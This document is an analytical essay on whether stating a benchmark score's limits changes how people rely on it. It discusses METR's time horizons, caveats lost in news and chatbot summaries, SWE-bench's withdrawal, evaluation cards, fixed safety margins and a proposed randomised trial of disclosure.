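There is therefore still no direct test of whether stating a benchmark score's limits changes how much weight people give it. Two related findings suggest, but do not show, that such a statement would make people follow a model less. Koetke and colleagues found that people believe research less when a scientist describes its limits, and Yin and colleagues found that people follow a model less when its stated accuracy is low.

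Nobody knows what change in stated accuracy would affect reliance as much as a caveat does. If readers treated "90%, English leases only" like 88% with no caveat, Yin and colleagues' results suggest that their behaviour would hardly change. If they treated it like 70% with no caveat, they might rely on Heron much less. It is also uncertain whether a caveat would lower reliance or raise it. People in Ventura and colleagues' experiment trusted predictions slightly more after seeing a weakness, although that difference could be due to chance.

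The existing experiments also use scores that are easier to interpret than most benchmark results. Yin and colleagues told participants how accurately a model predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and participants then used the model for the same task. Heron's benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, but the lawyer wants Heron to review whole leases. None of these experiments included a caveat about construct validity, which would have to explain that difference.

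The decisions differ too. Participants judged one case at a time and could overrule the model each time. A law firm may make a single decision that applies to dozens of colleagues, most of whom will never see the card. But these experiments had correct answers, which most of the research on caveats lacked, so we can compare how much people relied on a model with how much they should have.

A caveat can probably change people's reliance on a model most before they have tried it. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, the effect of stated accuracy on switching fell by about three quarters once people learned how the model had done on their own cases. If the lawyer runs a careful trial, the score of 90 and its caveats should both matter less to her. Many officials and investors will never run a trial, and none of these studies examined how they interpret a score.

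## What happens to stated limits when a score is quoted elsewhere

Many of those officials and investors will see Heron's score of 90 in a news story, a sales presentation or a chatbot's answer rather than on its model card. The limits statement can help them only if those sources also include its caveats.

### Why a number leaves its caveats behind

One reason stated limits can get lost is what James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). Someone in an organisation draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The people who receive it can't easily check it, so they have to rely on whoever drew it.

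Suppose the law firm's technology manager reads Heron's whole card and sends the partners one line, "90% on a lease benchmark". A partner can't tell whether the manager judged the caveat about English law unimportant or never reached it. If the manager had instead written "expect about 75% on our leases", he would have left out just as much evidence but still given the partners the justified estimate. The partners are misled when he passes on the raw score and they assume he has already allowed for its limits.

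Another reason is commensuration, which Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens defined in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) as turning different qualities into a common metric. Campolo gives the example of GLUE in *State-of-the-Art* (2025). This benchmark combines nine language tasks into one unweighted average. In law, one model might score 95% at finding clauses and 55% at spotting missing ones, while another scores 75% at both. A leaderboard that lists only averages would show them as tied and leave out any warning about the first model's weakness at spotting missing clauses.

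Campolo argues that researchers accept this loss because rankings settle disputes. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, dismissed people working on speech recognition as "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers". Benchmarks later gave the field's funders quantitative evidence of progress, much as cost-benefit ratios did for the engineers Porter describes. People who adopted a ranking to settle disputes have little reason to repeat caveats that would reopen those disputes.

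The number of results in each paper makes this problem worse. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024) counted the experimental results in the tables of computational linguistics' 50 most cited papers from each year. Most of the recent papers had 100 to 300 results, and some had up to 1,000. Nobody could write a specific caveat for each of that many results, any of which can be copied from its table alone.

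### News stories

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether news stories repeat caveats from press releases. The researchers worked with nine press offices on 312 health press releases. In a random selection, they inserted a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news coverage of those releases and 10% of the coverage of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

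The press offices did not always follow the random assignment. When a release actually contained a caveat, 20% of the news coverage included one, compared with almost none when the release had no caveat. This comparison is less reliable than one based on the random assignment, because press offices partly chose which releases had caveats. But it suggests that journalists rarely add a caveat themselves and usually drop the one they are given.

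Dropping a caveat seems to bring little benefit. Adams and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduced a press release's coverage. Bott, Bratton and colleagues found in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019) that readers noticed the caution and were no less interested in the story.

A rate of one in five would greatly weaken even a good limits statement. Suppose 1,000 people learn of Heron's score, 50 from the model card and 950 from news stories, and a fifth of the news readers see the caveat. That makes 240 people who see it. If each of them lowers the weight they give the score from 0.8 to 0.6 and everyone else stays at 0.8, the average weight is:

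0.8 − 0.24 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75

People who started from the lawyer's estimate of 60 would on average expect about 82.6 from Heron, compared with 84 if nobody had seen a caveat and 78 if everyone had.

### Chatbot summaries

Many people now read chatbot summaries of long documents, and these may drop caveats too. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether summaries of scientific texts drew broader conclusions than the originals. An equivalent error with a model card would be turning "Heron answered 90% of 500 questions about English leases correctly" into "Heron is 90% accurate on legal questions".

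Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that two researchers tested ten language models on almost 5,000 summaries. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in people's (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If people overgeneralised in 10% of summaries, that ratio would imply about 35% for the models.

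Asking ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies did not make its summaries more reliable. Healthcare in Europe quotes Peters as saying that users may expect it to, but that the findings "prove the opposite". PsyPost lists the study's own limits. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only a few kinds of prompt, used mostly medical research, and compared the models' summaries with ones by experts, who may be more careful than most writers.

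The models tested are also old. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, but the chatbots of late 2026 are far more capable than any they tested. In December 2025, UC San Diego reported research on how language models alter the content they pass on, but it used models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemma-3-27B. Neither study is strong evidence about how a current chatbot would summarise a system card.

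Even a summary that a scientist would accept can mislead other readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differed in how they interpreted sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which describe a whole category without specifying how many cases they cover. "Heron handles commercial leases well" is another such sentence, and a buyer may think it covers her next lease.

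A chatbot could also help. A lawyer who would never reach page 140 of a system card can ask it which country's law the test questions covered and get the answer in seconds. But she has to know that this matters, and a reader who asks how good Heron is at legal work may well get only the score of 90.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is probably the best case for seeing what happens to stated limits, because many people have quoted it and its creators have written a great deal about what it does not mean. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) to express benchmark results in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time.

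METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

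odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^β

The chance of success is 50% when a task is exactly as long as the horizon. β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6, so the odds of success on a two-hour task are (12/2)^0.6, or about 2.9 to 1. A model with a "12-hour horizon" would therefore fail about a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

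A 50% success rate can also be a mix of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. A user whose work resembles the tasks it fails would get nothing from it. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

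METR published confidence intervals from the start, and it now corrects common misreadings on the results page. The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and unlike most work, they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than those of someone who knows the project.

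Readers misunderstood the measure anyway. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. "We mean those error bars", he wrote, and said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also noted that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

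A second note, which METR (2026) published in March, shows how much the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 depended on choices in the analysis:

| Choice | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Use only tasks that METR had kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Roughly correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

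The second row is odd because giving the model credit for extra successes lowers its horizon. Failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks. All the alternatives fall within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but below the published figure. Someone who quoted only "12 hours" would miss how uncertain the estimate was, and even with the interval they could miss that most reasonable changes lowered it.

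Transformer's *Against the METR graph* credits METR with being upfront about its unrealistic tasks but criticises it for being less upfront about its small and biased sample of people. Some critics relied on task data that METR itself had published. The post *How to game the METR plot* used this data to show that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models had advanced during 2025. METR later expanded the task set, so disclosure may have helped critics improve the measure even where it didn't change what most readers thought.

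### From METR's page to a headline

METR's page takes the place of a system card here, as the starting point for tracing the time horizon of Opus 4.6. METR added the model on 20 February 2026. The full estimate is that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing self-contained technical tasks that take a skilled person without prior context about 12 hours, though that figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

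The score next appears on a leaderboard, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which takes its figures directly from METR. The leaderboard explains that a model's duration depends on "the longest task that the model can complete". This explanation omits the success rate, so a reader would expect Opus 4.6 to finish a two-hour task every time. Epoch AI outlines METR's method lower on the same page, where a reader who continues can correct that impression.

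Five days after METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the chart as a measure of software development. It reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. The doubling METR reported was in task length, not quality, and METR had warned in January that doubling the horizon does not double how much work a model can automate. On 3 March, after the story appeared, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

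By November, an article about newer models carried the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The headline omits the success rate and the kind of work. If the week is METR's usual 50% horizon, these models would still fail about half of the tasks of that length.

However, the full headline continues "but It Still Fails the Judgment Test", so it does include one limit. METR had warned for over a year that its tasks were cleaner than real work, and in its November update it tested some of the work those tasks left out. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America put the weakness in its headline too. Journalists may find it easier to report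 a limit once somebody has measured it, because it is then a finding and not just a qualification.

Another limit was repeated, but with a different meaning. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult. That difficulty is a reason to trust each new horizon estimate less. Coast FM's February headline used "hard to measure" as a sign of how fast AI was developing. A reader could remember the caveat and give the chart more weight because of it.

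### How forecasters used it

Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio were among those who used it to argue for slowing AI development. Unlike a transistor count, a horizon is a statistical estimate, and its unit can mislead. METR made very different tasks comparable by measuring them all in human time, but the same proportional increase in time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

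Some forecasters knew the limits well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She gave the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she still gave it weight.

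She seems to have been right. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that by November recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, the top of her original range. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. But if she had ignored the 12-hour figure because of its caveats, her forecast would probably have been worse.

Longer extrapolations have less support. METR's January note discusses a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts when AI will automate AI research. The group's model assumes a rate at which each further doubling of the horizon gets easier. There is little data on this rate, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A forecaster can therefore state the interval around today's horizon correctly and still produce a date that depends mostly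 on an assumption like this one.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Extrapolating METR's chart gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the estimate from Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap suggests that people who applied the chart to research in general gave it far too much weight, as METR's written limits implied. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because Naam was comparing extrapolations with messier work.

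The trend has changed less than the individual horizons under re-analysis. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its results with more tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. In November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and other errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

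Readers should therefore rely more on the rate of progress on METR's tasks than on any one model's horizon, as the January note also recommends. They couldn't learn this from a general warning that the chart is uncertain. By May, METR had marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added longer tasks, and Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

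### National income and the impact factor

Some older metrics have carried well-known warnings for much longer. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets presented the US Senate with estimates of national income, the forerunner of gross domestic product (GDP). He left out unpaid housework, among other things, and wrote that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He also warned that a definite figure often gives a misleading impression of precision and simplicity.

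Economists still quote Kuznets's warning, and governments still treat GDP growth as a leading sign of success. China's government sets a growth target every year. Some of this weight is warranted, because GDP is useful for estimating tax revenue or spotting a recession. Kuznets's warning was about inferring welfare from it, so a finance minister who relies on GDP to plan a budget isn't ignoring him.

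The journal impact factor is closer to a benchmark score, because institutions use it to choose between candidates. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations that year to what it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. Suppose a journal published 100 articles in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 one of them received 401 citations and the other 99 received one each. Its impact factor would be 500 ÷ 100, or 5. This makes the impact factor a poor guide to the quality of any single article, and an even poorer guide to the quality of the article's author.

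Eugene Garfield, who devised the journal impact factor, warned against using it to judge individuals, and the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment repeated the warning in 2013. In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (2019), McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues examined documents from 129 universities in the US and Canada. Forty percent of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document and 13% expressed caution.

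These documents are guidelines, so they don't show how committees voted. Among the other 60% of research-intensive universities, some may have left the impact factor out because of the warnings, while others may have relied on it without writing it down. Even a committee that knows the warnings has a reason to use the impact factor, because it is easier to defend than a colleague's opinion. A committee buying Heron has the same reason to use its score.

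All three metrics remained very influential after their limits were public, so stating limits is not enough to prevent overuse. But none of these cases has a comparison group. Without Kuznets's warning, governments might have relied on national income even more, or fewer economists might have worked on alternatives. Forecasters might have treated 12 hours as exact if METR had not published intervals.

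The choice of cases also biases the comparison. People know about GDP, the impact factor and METR's chart because these metrics spread widely. If a clear warning led everyone to ignore a metric early on, few people would remember the metric or the warning, so famous examples tend to make warnings look less effective than they are.

Comparing coverage before and after a warning gives only weak evidence of the warning's effect. METR marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the same day it published its estimate for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Any change in how carefully journalists quoted METR's horizons afterwards could have come from either.

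## Other ways to build limits into a reported score

A separate caveat works only if readers find it, judge how much it matters and pass it on with the score. Evaluators can rely less on readers by changing how the score appears, turning missing documentation into a warning, or withdrawing the benchmark. People who use a score can also decide how to allow for its limits before seeing the score.

### Intervals and tied ranks

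Printing an interval or a range of ranks instead of a single figure mainly helps when somebody quotes the result, because anyone who copies the whole entry also copies the uncertainty. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives an interval for each model's score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark for AI agents. Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1, under the heading "2nd on APEX-Agents".

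If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, two scores have to differ by about 5.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is enough to work out which ranks are plausible for each of the five models Mercor lists:

| Model | Score | Rank by score | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6 ± 3.9 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.0 ± 4.1 | 2 | 1–3 |
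| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5 ± 4.0 | 3 | 2–4 |
| GPT 5.5 | 38.4 ± 3.9 | 4 | 3–5 |
| GPT 5.4 | 36.0 ± 3.8 | 5 | 4–5 |

Fable 5 could therefore be anywhere from first to third among these five, though a task-by-task comparison might narrow that.

A range of ranks also saves readers a calculation they could easily get wrong. The 7.1-point gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.8 is larger than chance would usually produce, but their intervals overlap slightly, so a reader might call them tied. Simple ties don't work well here either, because Fable 5 is too close to both models to separate from either, while Gemini 3.5 Flash is clearly ahead of Opus 4.8.

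Nobody seems to have tested whether people choose differently when they see ranges of ranks. The evidence on intervals around single figures is discouraging, since readers pay little attention to the intervals' width, and adding an interval can make people slightly more likely to follow a forecast. A range of ranks might do better because it changes the answer even for a buyer who only wants to know which model came second.

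Sellers could exploit the format, though. The maker of Fable 5 could advertise it as "statistically tied for first", and the smaller the benchmark, the more models could be advertised that way. The ranges also reflect only chance, so Heron could be alone in first place on a test of English leases and still be a poor choice for a lawyer in Texas.

### Naming a conclusion the score does not support

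Heron's maker could write beside the 90%, "This score does not show how accurately Heron reviews leases outside English law." With the usual caveat, that all 500 questions concern English law, the lawyer has to work out the implication herself. Stating it directly should make it easier for her to discount the score by the right amount.

The evidence for this is indirect. A sentence that rejects one particular conclusion is somewhere between the factual limitations that barely affected clinicians and the "low quality" label that lowered the public's trust.

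A developer could satisfy the format by rejecting a conclusion nobody would draw, for example that Heron can replace a law firm. Readers might also assume the score supports every conclusion the developer didn't reject.

Developers sometimes do the reverse and name a conclusion that still holds despite a known problem. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, ddxgz discusses a footnote that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7. The company had found signs that the model had memorised some problems in SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks. It wrote that Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 by the same margin when those problems were excluded, which helps someone deciding whether to upgrade. But Anthropic still reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and ddxgz objects that it did not say which problems it had flagged or what the score would be without them. Without that information, readers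 can't tell how far to discount the 64.3%.

### Warnings generated from missing information

Both these options need the developer's cooperation. The displays in *Evaluation Cards* need less, because software checks the public record for missing details and prints a warning when it finds any. A developer can still leave out a setting, but readers will see that it did.

The displays have two modes. Research mode lists the missing fields and the differences in setup between conflicting scores. Summary mode, the default, is for policymakers and other non-technical readers. It describes the same missing settings with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark also has a short note with headings for what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

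The team interviewed technical and policy specialists between February and April 2026. The abstract and two passages on limitations give the number of interviews as ten, but the main text gives 12 and a table lists 12 people individually, so 12 is probably correct. Five of the interviewees worked at least partly in policy, and all five said that policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. One, who runs evaluations at a government agency, thought the displays were better than "all of these other means" of reviewing results. The policy head of a non-profit called the time the displays saved "huge".

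These interviews don't show that anyone made a different decision. Someone who saves time may reach the same conclusion sooner, and nobody compared choices made with and without the warnings. The team also recruited people through its own networks and acknowledges that it may have missed critical views.

The warning about missing settings may also be too common to be useful. It would apply to 202 of the 213 results for GPT-5, and to 98% of the results on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. A policymaker who sees the warning beside nearly every score can't use it to choose between scores and may soon stop reading it.

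The plain wording can also mislead. A developer that published its exact prompts but not the maximum answer length could apparently still get a warning that its prompting is undocumented.

Warnings about conflicting scores are rarer and so more informative. For 166 models, at least two organisations had reported MMLU-Pro results, and only six entries had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. In one case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another evaluator reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes and the two may have tested different ones. There is no warning yet for leaked test questions, which could matter more than any of these settings, but the team plans to add one.

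### Withdrawing a benchmark

Readers don't have to discount a score if nobody publishes it. OpenAI tried to end the publication of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it had helped create. Each task comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI had paid experienced engineers to filter out bad tasks in 2024, and the benchmark became a standard part of model announcements.

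OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported two problems, the first of which was faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out.

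OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models found hard, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

The second problem was leaked answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from only the task's ID.

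Faulty tests lower scores by marking correct work as wrong, while memorised answers raise them by letting a model pass without solving the problem. Readers given a caveat that mentioned both still wouldn't know whether a score was too high or too low. This is a good reason to withdraw a benchmark instead of adding another warning.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement until better tests were available.

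Other developers did not immediately stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *SWE-bench Verified*, a third-party list on the site There's AI For That, includes developers' own scores for Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, still had a section on the benchmark. R&D World (2026) printed the two models' scores, 95.0% and 95.5%, in a comparison table that listed "NA" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

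A reader could easily fill that gap, because Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from an independent tester, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 82.6%. Vals AI kept testing new models, including OpenAI's, until about September. It then archived the benchmark because scores had become too high to separate the best models, and did not mention OpenAI's audit as a reason. Anthropic's system card of 1 September also has no section on SWE-bench Verified. Some developers did eventually stop reporting scores on it, but perhaps only because nearly every leading model scored above 90%.

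Claude Opus 5 has the top score on the Vals AI leaderboard, 97%. It failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. OpenAI had described such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. The score alone doesn't show whether Opus 5 memorised solutions or is good at guessing what the tests require. If neither is true, the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought.

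Epoch AI keeps its *SWE-bench Verified* results online with the label "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name, a milder remedy than withdrawal. Readers are much more likely to notice the label than a footnote, and researchers can still study the old scores. But readers can't tell from it what the flaws are or whether comparisons between models still hold.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also had serious problems. The day after OpenAI's announcement, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the choice. OpenAI later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. It reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken"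 tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation. This time, OpenAI did not name a specific replacement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anthropic's September system card still included SWE-bench Pro.

Withdrawal also lets developers drop tests they do badly on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, when OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 80.3% and GPT-5.5 had 58.6%. OpenAI's motives don't undermine its audits, because it published examples of the faults, which anyone can check. Motives do matter if a company withdraws a benchmark without giving evidence or audits only the benchmarks it is losing.

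### Margins fixed in advance

A rule can change a decision even if the reader ignores the caveats. Suppose the law firm wants software that is at least 80% accurate on its own leases. Before looking at any products, the partners agree to deduct 15 points from a benchmark score unless the benchmark's questions resemble the firm's work. Heron's 90 becomes 75, so the firm doesn't buy it, even if the lawyer still expects it to be 84% accurate.

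If the partners had deducted only the margin of error printed on Heron's card instead of 15 points, Heron would have scored 87.4 and passed. To justify deducting 15 points, the firm would need evidence, such as how far earlier products had fallen short of their benchmark scores when used on its own leases. A fixed deduction is also unfair to a developer whose test is better than the rule assumes.

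In a test for dangerous abilities, the margin instead lowers the score that triggers stronger safeguards. If a developer requires those safeguards at a score of 50% and sets a margin of 10 points, a model that scores 42% gets them. The developer, which is the first to read its own results, has then committed itself to applying the margin.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, includes part of such a rule. It commits the company to test its models regularly against risk thresholds and publish the findings. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much applying a threshold can depend on judgement. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified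 the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

Both caveats are sensible, but Anthropic must have known about the simulated targets before it ran the test. A binding rule would have settled in advance what a score in that range should trigger. If Anthropic decided only after seeing the result, the caveats gave it a reason to discount an unwelcome finding.

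Other decisions in the same document are closer to a safety margin. Anthropic judged with "some uncertainty" that the model fell short of a higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. For cybersecurity, it chose a wider margin than its safeguard tests might strictly require, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. In these cases the uncertainty affects what the model will do, even if no user reads about it. But Anthropic describes the wider cybersecurity margin as a choice while it improves the filters, so it could narrow the margin later.

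No comparison shows whether fixed margins lead to better decisions about AI models. One reason for doubt is that a binding rule for Porter's Army engineers only moved the argument to how they calculated the benefits. A developer that has to stay below a threshold might similarly choose an easier version of the rule or a test its model is likely to fail.

### A trial of disclosure itself

It would not be very hard to test directly whether a limits statement changes the weight of a score. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same model card for Heron, with one difference:

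| Card | Text beside the score of 90% | Likely effect, judging by related experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Nothing about limits | Baseline |
| General disclaimer | "As with all benchmarks, results may vary." | Somewhat less weight |
| Specific caveat | "All 500 questions concern leases under English law." | Less weight, if readers see why it matters |
| Interval | "95% confidence interval: 87% to 93%" | Little change, or slightly more weight |

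The participants should be people who choose software for law firms. Before seeing the card, they would learn that earlier products had been right about 60% of the time on real leases, then estimate Heron's accuracy on them. This first estimate matters because the formula for weight becomes unstable when the estimate is close to 90. After reading the card, they would estimate again and choose between Heron, a rival product and no purchase. Paying them for accurate estimates and good choices would give them a reason to read carefully.

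To tell whether the new estimates were better, the researchers would need to know Heron's true accuracy. They could use a real model under an invented name and have lawyers mark its work on several hundred leases from England and Texas. Half the participants in each group would choose for an English firm and half for a Texan one. A good caveat should lower estimates for the Texan firm much more than for the English one. If both fell equally, the caveat would have made readers more suspicious without making them better calibrated.

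The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A reasonable choice is d = 0.15, about the effect that a numerical range had on trust in van der Bles and colleagues' online experiments. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the number needed in each of two groups is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 700

If people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, this effect would be a change of 0.045 and would move the lawyer's estimate by about 1.4 points. Four groups would need 2,800 people in all. If the researchers compared each of the three limits with the plain card and used a stricter standard to allow for the extra comparisons, they would need about 930 people per group, or 3,700 in all.

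With 700 people in each group, the trial would be less sensitive to changes in what people buy. If about half of one group chose Heron, the trial could reliably detect a difference of around 7.5 percentage points. It could detect a difference of about d = 0.3 between the English and Texan reactions. That should be enough if the caveat works, because the caveat is nearly irrelevant to one firm and crucial to the other.

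The researchers could also learn where a caveat fails. If they asked participants afterwards what the questions had covered, they could separate people who missed the caveat from those who saw it but didn't adjust their estimates. Each participant could then write a one-line recommendation to a colleague, and a new group could estimate Heron's accuracy from that line alone. Comparing the two groups' estimates would show how much of the caveat's effect remained in the second group.
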